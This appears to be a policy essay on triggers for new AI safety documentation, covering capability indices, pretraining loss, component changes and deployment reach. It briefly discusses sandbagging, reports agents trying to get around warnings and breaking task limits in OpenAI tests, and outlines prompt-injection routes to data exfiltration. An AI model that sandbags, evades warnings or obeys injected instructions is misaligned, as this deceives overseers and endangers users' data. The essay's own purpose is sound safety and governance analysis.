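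The test also has to specify how much time to think, how many attempts and which tools each model gets, because a model usually scores higher with more time, more attempts or better tools. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 at 158.7 on its capability index and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released the same day and which spends more computing on each answer, at 161.7. A developer that tested its old model with the standard amount of computing and its new one with the larger amount could report a three-point gain without having improved the model. It could also hide a real gain by testing the new model at low effort. Even careful evaluators sometimes compare models at different settings. An earlier Epoch AI table listed GPT-5.1 at the "high" reasoning setting and GPT-5.2 at "xhigh", so some of the 1.8-point difference between them may come from the setting.

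Capability comparisons for safety documentation should use the highest effort level that customers can buy for each model. If a release lets customers buy a higher level than before, they can do more with it, and the measured change in capability should include that gain.

Finally, the developer runs the tests and compares the difference in scores with its margin of error. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which the old model solves 60 and the new one 66. If the two results are independent, the 95% margin on the difference is about 13 percentage points, so a gain of 6 points could easily be luck. With 1,000 tasks, the margin is about 4 points, and a 6-point gain would be unlikely to be luck.

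### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Any single benchmark wears out. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that further progress hardly shows. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. It uses item response theory, which comes from educational testing and lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

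expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the expected score rises as capability passes that point.

Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. By the formula, a model that improves from 145.4 to 148.4 should go from 50% to 56% on WeirdML and from 50% to 65% on ARC-AGI. A three-point gain at the top of the scale, from 165 to 168, would raise the ARC-AGI score only from 98.4% to 99.1%, so a developer that relied on that benchmark alone could honestly report almost no change.

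Epoch AI estimates C, D and α together from a large table of benchmark results. It uses only the scores, not training compute, release dates or developers' names. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model gets a score only if at least four of its benchmark results lie between 10% and 90% after normalisation, because results outside that range provide little information about the model's position on the scale.

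The version of the index used in 2026 is Bayesian, which makes it much more useful for a trigger. The fitting program produces thousands of sets of values that are plausible given the results, each including a capability for every model. Epoch AI publishes each model's average with a 90% interval. To compare two models, an analyst can subtract the baseline's capability from the new model's within each set. If the gain exceeds three points in 80% of the sets, there is an 80% probability that the true gain exceeds three points, assuming the statistical model is right.

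Someone who has only the published intervals can make a rougher comparison. In Epoch AI's earlier table, Gemini 3 Pro scores about 154 (interval roughly 151.5 to 158.4) and the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 146.2 (143.7 to 149.4). The difference is a gain of 7.8 points. Taking the square root of the summed squares of the distances to the ends of the intervals gives a range of about 3.8 to 12.9 for that gain. In the later table, Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.1 (151.3 to 155.1), and the same calculation gives a gain of 7.2, with a range of about 4.7 to 9.9. Either table's figures would meet a three-point trigger.

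This shortcut treats the errors in the two scores as independent, but they are slightly related because both scores depend on the same estimates of benchmark difficulty. Shared errors tend to cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, so the true range is probably a little narrower. Looking only at whether the two intervals overlap is a worse mistake. If two models are three points apart and each has a margin of 1.9, their intervals overlap, but the margin on the difference is about 2.7, so the gain is probably real.

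Both scores must also come from the same edition of the index. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the earlier table, but GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead in the later one. Rankings can change this way even if neither model has changed, because new results and methods alter old scores. A developer that could mix editions could gain or lose a point or two by choosing which ones to use.

### Who bears the uncertainty

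A three-point trigger is incomplete without a rule for handling the margin of error. For recent leading models, the margin on the difference is typically 2.5 points. If the rule requires confidence that the gain exceeds three points, it applies only when the measured gain passes 5.5. If the developer has to show that the gain is below three points, the rule applies at a measured gain of 0.5. Ignoring the margin puts the threshold between the two, at a measured gain of three points.

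The measured gain seems the best default. With a three-point margin, a new model that is no more capable than the old one would appear to exceed it by that much only about 2% of the time, and the developer would then have to write an addendum. The exception is a model whose capability is poorly measured. Epoch AI gives Qwen3-Max, a 2025 model from Alibaba, a score of 143.8 with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8, which is too wide for the average to determine the result. But if the rule applied only when the gain was statistically certain, a developer could avoid it by making its model hard to measure.

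### Many small steps

Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Suppose a developer matches that pace with 12 releases a year, each adding about 1.2 points. A three-point trigger that compares each release with the one before never fires, although the developer's models improve by 14 points over the year. If each release is instead compared with the last documented one, the gain reaches 3.5 points by the third release after it. The trigger then fires at every third release, and the developer writes four documents a year.

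This count depends heavily on how the rule treats uncertainty. With the 2.5-point margin, a rule that requires confidence in the change first calls for documentation at the fifth release, while a rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer calls for it at every release.

OpenAI's releases from December 2025 to July 2026 closely resemble the invented case. The table uses Epoch AI's scores and leaves out the Pro, Mini, Nano and Instant versions and GPT-5.6's two lesser models. It assumes that GPT-5.2 had a system card and that OpenAI then wrote a new document only when a three-point rule required one.

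| Release | ECI | Gain over previous release | Gain over last documented release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | (start) | (start) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 0.3 | 3.2, document due |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 2.4 | 4.6, document due |

If each release is compared with the one before it, no release in these seven months would have needed a document, even though the total gain was 7.8 points. GPT-5.3 Codex missed the cut-off by a tenth of a point, which shows how arbitrary any cut-off is. This arbitrariness matters less with the second baseline, because the gain carries over and counts towards GPT-5.4's total a month later.

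### Crossing a danger threshold

A general score doesn't show whether a model has become able to do a particular dangerous thing. Developers use named thresholds for that, such as the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Each threshold is a fixed level of capability in one area of risk and doesn't depend on what the previous model could do.

GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model that OpenAI released in May 2026, shows that the two tests can give conflicting results. It was the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as High capability in two risk areas. Its general score on the ECI is 143.6, about 15 points below GPT-5.5. o3, which came out a year earlier, scores higher at 147.1, but OpenAI had found that it did not reach High in any area.

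This may be because the newer model is better at the specific tasks that matter for those risks, because OpenAI changed its tests, or because OpenAI was being cautious, since a developer can treat a model as High before it has proof. Whatever the reason, a developer that compared GPT-5.5 Instant with its best earlier model on general benchmarks would have found a large drop in ability and no reason to write safety documentation.

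A developer can't avoid crossing a danger threshold by taking small steps, because the threshold doesn't depend on a baseline that resets with each release. But once a developer's models are all High, the next one is High too, and the threshold gives no further information until someone defines a level above it. Two models on the same side of the threshold can still differ enormously, so a documentation rule also needs to measure the general change in capability, or at least the change within each area of risk. Epoch AI has begun to build tools for measuring change by area, and its *Epoch Capabilities Index* includes versions for separate domains, including cybersecurity.

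### Google's "material increase"

Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, calls for a further assessment when a later version of a model has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". This wording covers new skills as well as higher scores, and it doesn't go out of date when a benchmark saturates.

Raters of such policies have objected that Google's wording relies on noticing a jump in capability after it has happened, though in one sense every capability test does. The wording is also circular in practice, because Google has to assess a new version to find out whether it needs assessing. If Google looks only casually, it may miss a gain in an area that nobody thought to check. Google could mostly solve this by running a short, fixed set of tests on every version and reserving the full assessment for versions that show a jump. Assessing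 versions on a regular schedule would also mostly solve it, because the schedule wouldn't depend on anyone noticing a jump.

The missing number is harder to defend, because without one an outsider can't show that Google was wrong to treat a three-point gain on the ECI as immaterial. Such vagueness is common in the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies for SaferAI, which rates AI companies, against standards drawn from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" without giving measurable conditions for them.

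Stelling and colleagues concede that this flexibility may be pragmatic while the science is still developing. That is a fair defence of a policy on when to halt development, where choosing a bad number could do great harm, but it is a much weaker defence for documentation. If Google picked three points and later decided that five was better, it would have written a few unnecessary addenda.

### Anthropic's own index

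Anthropic already keeps a numerical measure of model capability, which Google's wording lacks. It added its own tests to Epoch AI's method, so it can score a model before anyone outside the company has access. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes on the index, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results connect the internal and public data, so scores on Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's aren't directly comparable.

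In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of its leading models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises by about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 scored about 1 point above it, which is within the margin of error. Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had announced nine days earlier and kept from general release, scored about 5.8 points above it, equal to about five months of progress on the trend.

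Distance from a trend would make a bad documentation trigger, although it is a good way to look for acceleration, and Anthropic uses it for that. A model that is exactly on the trend line a year after its baseline has gained 13.6 points, but its distance from the trend is zero. The faster a company normally improves, the more change such a rule would leave undocumented.

On the public index, Opus 4.7 scores about 1 point higher than Opus 4.6 in a direct comparison, with a range of roughly −1.5 to 3.4. A three-point rule would probably not have required a new card for Opus 4.7, though Anthropic wrote one. Private benchmark questions are less likely to end up in training data, but outsiders can't rerun the tests. If a company used its own private index as a legal trigger, everyone else would have to trust its results.

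### Pretraining loss as a rival measure

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare models by how well they predict text after pretraining, which requires no benchmarks. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 80% has a loss of 0.22. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, which is 2 for the first model and 1.25 for the second. Lower loss and lower perplexity both mean better prediction.

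Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity could also trigger documentation, with a document due whenever the loss falls by a set amount.

Pretraining loss has some advantages as a test of change in capability. The developer knows it when pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning begins, so it can give early warning. It also shows changes too small for most benchmarks to detect. Pachocki published loss figures for 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on a fixed set of the company's own code that the models had not trained on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year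 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December 2026 by publishing the company's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but doubts that it can be the basis for a limit, because it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures behind the argument, which are scores for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's index. Epoch AI's public scores are close to these.

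| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 differ in loss by only about 0.002, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses and score 130, 133 and 140. A trigger based on loss would have required safety documentation for GPT-4.5 but not for o3, because o3's loss is so close to GPT-4o's. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

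The pattern extends beyond a few models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. The two models are 27 points apart on the public ECI. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, the ECI rose about half as fast as it did for the best open models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this result applies to the leading closed models, but OpenAI's history suggests that the fraction could be even larger for them.

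Loss is also difficult to compare between companies, since each measures it on its own data and in its own units. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that even OpenAI's series may not correct for a change in how its software splits text into tokens. Comparing companies matters less for a change test, because the baseline normally comes from the same developer. A bigger problem is that developers could game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would make it look weaker than it is. They still think perplexity limits would help somewhat with pacing alongside other measures.

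If loss falls sharply, the new model is very likely more capable, and the developer should plan for a system card. The developer learns almost nothing if loss stays flat, and has to test the finished model. Kaplan also prefers a measure taken after all training, such as the ECI, as one part of a wider system.

### When the tests stop working

Measurement has become harder as models have improved. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures models by their time horizon, the length of task (in hours of work for a human expert) that a model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66, which allows for anything from almost no change to a thirteenfold increase. The interval was wide mainly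 because the task set was saturated. METR had few very long tasks, and its staff had to guess how long a person would need for many of them.

By November, METR had published an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some of the new tasks need judgement, such as designing AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the models' evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

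An index made mostly of tasks that a computer can check will track coding and mathematics closely but judgement poorly. A documentation trigger based on such an index could miss a future model whose judgement improves sharply while its coding scores, already near the top, barely move. A rule can reduce this risk by not counting a saturated benchmark as evidence that nothing has changed. Epoch AI's minimum of four informative results would also make a good legal minimum. A developer that can't produce four benchmarks on which both models score between 10% and 90% would have to write the document.

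A model can also do worse in a test than in use, often because the developer wrote poor prompts or gave it too little time to think. But it may also recognise a test and hold back, which researchers call sandbagging. Stelling and colleagues list this among the reasons managing AI risk is harder than managing risk in older industries. The measured change in capability may still be accurate if the old and new models hold back equally, but the test can miss a large gain if only the new one does.

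Evaluators can make this less likely by briefly training the model on the test tasks, which makes it more likely to show skills it already has. Pretraining loss provides another check, because Kaplan's lower bound makes it suspicious if loss falls sharply but benchmark scores don't rise. Neither check rules out careful deception. However, most undocumented updates have more ordinary explanations, and a developer's own advertising can help expose them. A company that announces big gains to customers will struggle to argue that the same release had no material increase in performance.

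A more philosophical objection is that capability has no natural unit. We can't tell whether a rise from 130 to 133 on the ECI is the same amount of capability as a rise from 160 to 163. METR's scale has the same problem, even though it is measured in minutes and hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for an AI hardly changes between 2-minute tasks and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trigger set at every doubling would require documentation for smaller improvements in some parts of the scale than in others.

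The ECI formula can be rearranged as ln(p / (1 − p)) = α × (C − D), where p is the expected score. A three-point gain therefore multiplies the odds p / (1 − p) on a given benchmark by the same factor wherever the model starts. On ARC-AGI that factor is about 1.9. Equal steps on the index thus have a consistent meaning for benchmark scores, but not for danger. A three-point gain might add nothing to a model's ability to help make a weapon, or it might supply the last skill the model needed.

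This problem matters less for a documentation trigger than for most uses of the index. The trigger only has to identify releases that differ enough for the old model card to mislead readers, not measure how much more dangerous a model has become. If a three-point gain turns out to represent a larger change at 170 than at 150, regulators can lower the threshold, provided that the law lets them.

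## Testing by new modalities, tools and other system parts

A developer can make a system more dangerous without changing the model. For example, a chatbot connected to customers' email accounts can send a private message to the wrong person. Aviation and nuclear engineers can base a safety argument on a stable design, but Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that an AI system's risks also change with the software around the model and the setting in which people use it. A component trigger requires documentation when that software or setting changes, regardless of training compute or benchmark scores.

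### How the same weights become more dangerous

Web browsing gives a model information that it didn't learn in training. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that browsing somewhat improved models' scores on a test of obscure practical knowledge about making biological threats. Browsing also exposes a model to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a web page or email to make the model follow them instead of the user's. The possible damage depends on the model's other tools. An attacker can steal little from a model that only reads web pages, but a model that can also open the user's files and fill in online forms might leak a document.

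Code execution and computer control let a model act on its mistakes. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent may buy the wrong product or delete a database before anyone notices.

The reasoning budget, or how much computing a model may use on a task, affects dangerous skills too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can write working attacks on software. GPT-6 Sol beat the older GPT-5.6 Sol when both used similar numbers of tokens, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached a higher maximum score (30.3% against 22.1%) by using many more tokens. Longer running times also give a model more opportunities for unwanted actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes pausing internal access to a model built for long tasks because it had failed in ways that existing tests didn't catch.

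New kinds of input need their own tests, because refusals that work for text may not work for pictures or speech. GPT-5.1 Thinking matched its predecessor on a text test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), but OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that it did worse on self-harm requests that included images. OpenAI also used voice tests to compare its GPT-Live voice models with the earlier voice mode. The larger model scored higher than the earlier mode on illicit behavior (0.97 versus 0.74) and lower on emotional reliance (0.82 versus 0.88).

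Safety filters can differ between customers using the same model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) documents that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API lacks. OpenAI also gives vetted security workers a version of GPT-6 Sol that refuses fewer requests about cyberattacks.

### Running the checklist

The developer starts by listing the parts of the system that could affect its risks. Abraham and Bucknall's list is a good starting point: system prompts, classifiers (the filters that judge requests and answers), retrieval systems, routing, tool access, computing budgets and tokenizers. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating whole AI systems, also includes permissions, memory and monitoring.

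Next, the developer records the specific state of each part at the last documented release. "Has a terminal" would be too vague for ChatGPT agent, for example, because its terminal could at first make only certain download requests. OpenAI had also turned off memory and made the agent pause on sensitive sites if the user looked away. OpenAI wrote that it might revisit all three restrictions. Lifting any of them would make the system riskier without adding a new tool.

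Before each release, the developer compares the current state with the record. It should log every difference, but it isn't practical to rerun every test or write an addendum for each one. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) recommend thresholds for deciding which changes to tell users about.

Srivastava suggests that developers choose tests by noting which components each piece of safety evidence depends on, and how much. If a component is critical to the evidence, a major change makes the evidence invalid, a minor change requires a retest, and a patch requires a person to check that the evidence still holds. If the component is relevant but not critical, a major change requires a retest, a minor change requires a check, and a patch requires nothing. Nobody has tested the method on a real system, but it is right to base the choice of tests on whether the published results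 would still be true.

The table applies that question to common changes.

| Component | A log entry is enough if | New tests are needed if |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and connected accounts | A replacement does the same job with the same permissions | The model can reach new private data, read text from strangers or take a new kind of action |
| Internet access | Access becomes narrower | Access opens or widens |
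| System prompt | Only tone or format changes | Instructions on refusals, permissions or user confirmation change |
| Filters and monitors | They block at least as much on a fixed test set | They block less, or cover fewer users |
| Reasoning budget or running time | The maximum stays within what the developer tested | Customers can exceed the tested maximum |
| Images and voice | Software turns speech into text before the model receives it | The model takes in or produces images or sound directly |
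| Router | It shifts questions between documented models | It can send questions to an undocumented one |

The row on reasoning budgets is the hardest to apply, because developers rarely test every setting. According to the website 4o4-ai, OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as a good guide to GPT-5.5 Pro, but tests Pro separately where the extra computing could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. Relying on GPT-5.5's results is reasonable for ordinary refusals. For skills such as finding software vulnerabilities, the developer should test the highest setting on sale, as in a capability comparison.

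### Codex and its internet access

OpenAI launched Codex, a coding agent that runs on the company's servers, in May 2025. It documented the launch in an eight-page supplement, *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025). Codex used codex-1, a version of o3 trained further on coding. OpenAI repeated its standard refusal and jailbreak tests and then covered four risks specific to the product: users might ask for malware, hidden instructions might hijack the agent, the agent might write bad code, and it might claim to have finished work that it hadn't.

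The addendum included new tests for these risks. Codex-1 refused 97% of a large set of malware requests and ignored 98% of injected instructions. After extra training, it admitted failure on 85% of impossible tasks, up from 15%. For severe dangers, OpenAI mostly relied on the o3 card, reasoning that codex-1 had similar coding scores. Its Safety Advisory Group determined that the model was below the High threshold in all three tracked areas.

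Much of this assessment depended on the sandbox Codex worked in, an isolated environment with no internet access during a task. OpenAI listed this isolation as a protection against three of the four risks. It said that without the isolation, the agent might flood a website with requests, destroy data in a remote database, or read a malicious page while looking up documentation.

On June 3, 18 days after the addendum, OpenAI let users give Codex internet access, which was off by default. *Codex agent internet access* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that this access exposed users to prompt injection and theft of code or secrets. The same update added voice dictation and let Codex revise an existing pull request (a proposed code change) instead of opening a new one (McKay, *OpenAI's Codex Gets a Major Upgrade*).

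Voice dictation and revised pull requests need only a log entry, provided that users still review the code. Internet access needs new tests, even though it is off by default, because any eligible user can turn it on. OpenAI can reuse the refusal scores because they depend mainly on the model, but not the 98% result on injected instructions, because it obtained that result when the agent couldn't read web pages. OpenAI covered configurable network access in its September 2025 addendum for the next Codex model, described in LLMBase's *OpenAI GPT-5-Codex System Card Addendum Reveals Safety Measures for Agentic Coding* (2025).

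### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with a full system card. It was a new model in the o3 family that combined the abilities of the earlier products deep research, which writes reports from many online sources, and Operator, which clicks through websites in a remote browser. It could also run code in a terminal and connect to outside services such as Google Drive.

Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that OpenAI treated its agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, the first time it had done so for any product. A model meets the High threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but its earlier models had already been close to the threshold. It reasoned that recent improvements might each look minor but could together push a model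 over the threshold, so it turned on the safeguards that High models require.

A general capability test might have missed the difference between ChatGPT Agent and o3. The review *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* found that the two performed much alike on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities. SecureBio, an outside group that tested the agent for OpenAI, found a difference only in tasks that benefit from retrieving and analyzing many sources. On ten hard biology questions that required searching the literature, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. The model and the tools changed together, so these results can't separate their effects, but the pattern suggests that the tools account for much of the improvement.

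In the card, OpenAI also warned that prompt injections could do more harm than in earlier launches because the agent had access to more tools at once. In browser tests, the agent ignored 95% of irrelevant instructions, up from 89% for the o3 version of Operator. But it resisted only 67% of attacks designed to make it fetch and leak private data, down from 75%.

SecureBio also had a component problem. Partway through its tests, the agent apparently stopped doing long chains of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. The agent's scores on the affected questions fell below o3's. A developer that doesn't record the system's settings with each result can't tell whether a later difference comes from the model or from another part of the system.

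### Dots, and internet access in 2026

OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, are a clearer example because OpenAI built them on GPT-6 Astra, a model it had already released and documented. Dots are always-on agents, each with its own cloud computer, browser and connected tools, and a new time-budget setting guides how long they work. OpenAI documented them in an appendix to Astra's system card and carried over the model's ratings of High for biology and chemistry and Critical, the level above High, for cybersecurity.

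The ratings didn't change, but the new access created new risks for OpenAI to assess. Dots read incoming email without being asked and keep working while their permissions change. OpenAI sent them 16,600 malicious test emails, and none succeeded. Human testers found weaknesses in how Dots handled sensitive disclosures and how they asked for confirmation, so OpenAI revised its confirmation rules and retested some of the scenarios.

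Another new test gave Dots a series of related tasks with different limits on what they were allowed to do. When OpenAI raised the number of tasks between the first and the last from five to ten, the share of runs with a flagged violation rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. None of the violations were severe, but a test with one task at a time couldn't have shown the increase. The time budget seemed to matter less. In a test of whether the model obeyed warnings, it tried to get around them in 17.2% of runs when given four minutes and 15.0% when given a simulated year, though OpenAI cautions that the model may have engaged less with the longer setting.

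Internet access also changed how OpenAI assessed models it hadn't released. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra's cyber skills as signs that developing and testing models internally had become riskier. OpenAI responded in part by cutting models off from the internet, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*.

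### Strengths and weaknesses of a list

People can usually agree on whether a release adds a new modality, tool or other system part. Any subscriber could check whether Codex had internet access, for example. The developer also knows the answer before launch, without running a benchmark.

This advantage is smaller for parts that users can't see, such as filters, routers and system prompts. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine AI companies and found that eight kept public release notes but only two flagged changes relevant to safety. None of the seven companies with a chatbot disclosed which dated version of the model the chatbot was running. A component rule therefore needs a log that an auditor can inspect.

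A list also goes out of date. One written for the chatbots of 2023 might well have left out time budgets or agents that delegate work to other agents. A catch-all question can help, such as whether the system can reach, remember or do anything that the documented one couldn't. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes a broader rule, under which OpenAI must make updates if new integrations raise risk. That rule covers inventions nobody has thought of yet, but it is less clear than a yes-or-no question because someone has to judge whether the risk has risen.

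Medical regulation offers another solution. Ferrario and Hatherley describe the US Food and Drug Administration's framework for medical AI, under which manufacturers specify in advance which changes they expect and how they will make them safely. OpenAI could have done the same in the May addendum by naming internet access as a possible change and committing to tests for it.

A simple checklist treats trivial and serious changes alike. If every "yes" requires an addendum, both voice dictation and internet access require one. If the rule instead requires a certain number of changes, three cosmetic changes can trigger an addendum while one dangerous tool does not. Sorting changes by the evidence they affect, as in the table, mostly fixes this, though it leaves more room for disagreement.

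The bigger gap is that a list of parts outside the weights misses improvements to the model itself. In May 2025 OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model behind Operator with one based on o3 and kept the same layered approach to safety (OpenAI, 2025). The product still used a browser to do tasks for people, but its resistance to attacks that tried to make it fetch and leak private data rose from 58% to 75%, though the next model change might lower it. Adding "model" to the list would flag the swap but wouldn't show whether it mattered, so a component test needs to be paired with a capability test.

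### Splitting a launch into parts

Suppose a developer wants to sell an agent that browses the web, reads the user's files and sends email. If it launched all three tools together, the system would obviously need new tests. But suppose it adds browsing in January, file access in March and email in May. If the rule lets the developer compare each change with the version just before it, the developer can call every change minor and never write safety documentation.

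A rule requiring an addendum for every serious change would catch all three steps, but each addendum might test only the new tool, and the main danger comes from the combination of tools. By May, instructions on a malicious web page can make the agent find a private file and email it to a stranger, which was impossible with any one tool alone.

Using the last documented release as the baseline solves the first problem, as it does for small gains in capability. To solve the second, the developer has to test the tools together. Testing every pair soon becomes a lot of work, since six tools make 15 pairs and 12 make 66. It takes less work to look for complete routes to harm and test each new one. For example, a stranger's text could lead the model to read private data and send it out of the system.

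Small changes can also add up without creating an obvious new route. A filter might become slightly more permissive in each of ten updates. Srivastava's method doesn't model this, and he recommends that organizations set their own limit on cumulative change. A developer could, for instance, rerun its main safety tests after every ten logged changes or every three months, whichever comes first. The time limit matters because a developer could avoid reaching ten by combining several changes into one log entry.

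## Testing by how widely a model is deployed

A model's flaws do more harm when more people use it. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in a million, and each user has 20 conversations a month. With 5,000 users, this happens about once every ten months. With 100 million users, it happens about 2,000 times a month. A deployment trigger therefore requires safety documentation once a model reaches a certain number of people or businesses, even if its training compute is low and its abilities have barely changed.

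### Wide use and catastrophic risk

Some harms matter only when a model is widely used. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that argues against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it. One such answer hardly matters, but millions could sway public opinion. This could happen even if the chatbot is not near the frontier and nobody misuses it. Röttger and colleagues believe that such harms are almost certainly happening already, but they don't think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe. Documentation for a widely used model with unremarkable capabilities should therefore concentrate on bias and accuracy, and can cover weapons in less detail.

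The number of users is a poor guide to catastrophic risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* notes that the number of users correlates with accidents and, to some extent, with misuse. It may not correlate with the risk that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, or that someone steals the model before release. One capable attacker with the right model could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

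A model can be dangerous even when few people use it, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview shows. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had an early version from February 24, 2026, and that a small set of cybersecurity partners got access in April. Anthropic didn't plan a general release because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. Anthropic published a system card anyway, but a rule based on user numbers would have required one for a popular homework helper and not for Mythos Preview. Wide deployment can be a good reason to require documentation, but a model should never be exempt just because it has few users.

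### Who holds the numbers

Reach has no single measure, and the developer often doesn't have the figure that a rule would need.

| Measure | Who has the information | When they have it |
|---|---|---|
| Registered users | The company that runs the app or website | After launch, or before it if the model replaces one already in the product |
| Business customers | The developer and any cloud companies that resell access | At signing for large contracts, otherwise after launch |
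| Free or paid access | The developer, and anyone who looks at the price list | Before launch |
| API or consumer product | The developer knows which it offers, but each API customer holds the count of its own users | Before launch for the type of access, after launch for the count |
| Downloadable weights | Hosting sites count downloads, but nobody counts private copies | After release, and never completely |
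| Use inside the company | Only the developer | As soon as staff get access |

For apps and websites, Röttger and colleagues would count the registered users who send a specific model more than a set number of requests in a month. The minimum should be above one, to leave out people who tried the model once. If a site doesn't require an account, the company can count IP addresses instead, though someone who uses several addresses will be counted more than once. Surveys don't work well because most ChatGPT users don't know which model they are using.

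People who use a model through an API are harder to count because one API customer might be a student and another might run an app with a million users. Röttger and colleagues propose that the company behind each app report how many users it has, and that a regulator add up the totals for each model. This would count some people twice, but the researchers expect the effect to be negligible.

When a model's weights are downloadable, a single download might serve nobody or a large company's entire customer base. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that hosting sites publish periodic figures, since developers of open models may be unable to track use. Even these figures would miss people running private copies. A simpler documentation trigger would treat publishing the weights as unlimited reach. The developer can't cap the number of users after release, and it knows this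 beforehand.

Price and type of access are easy to check but are weak evidence of how dangerous a model is. A $200 subscription keeps out casual users, but not a criminal who expects to make more than $200 with it.

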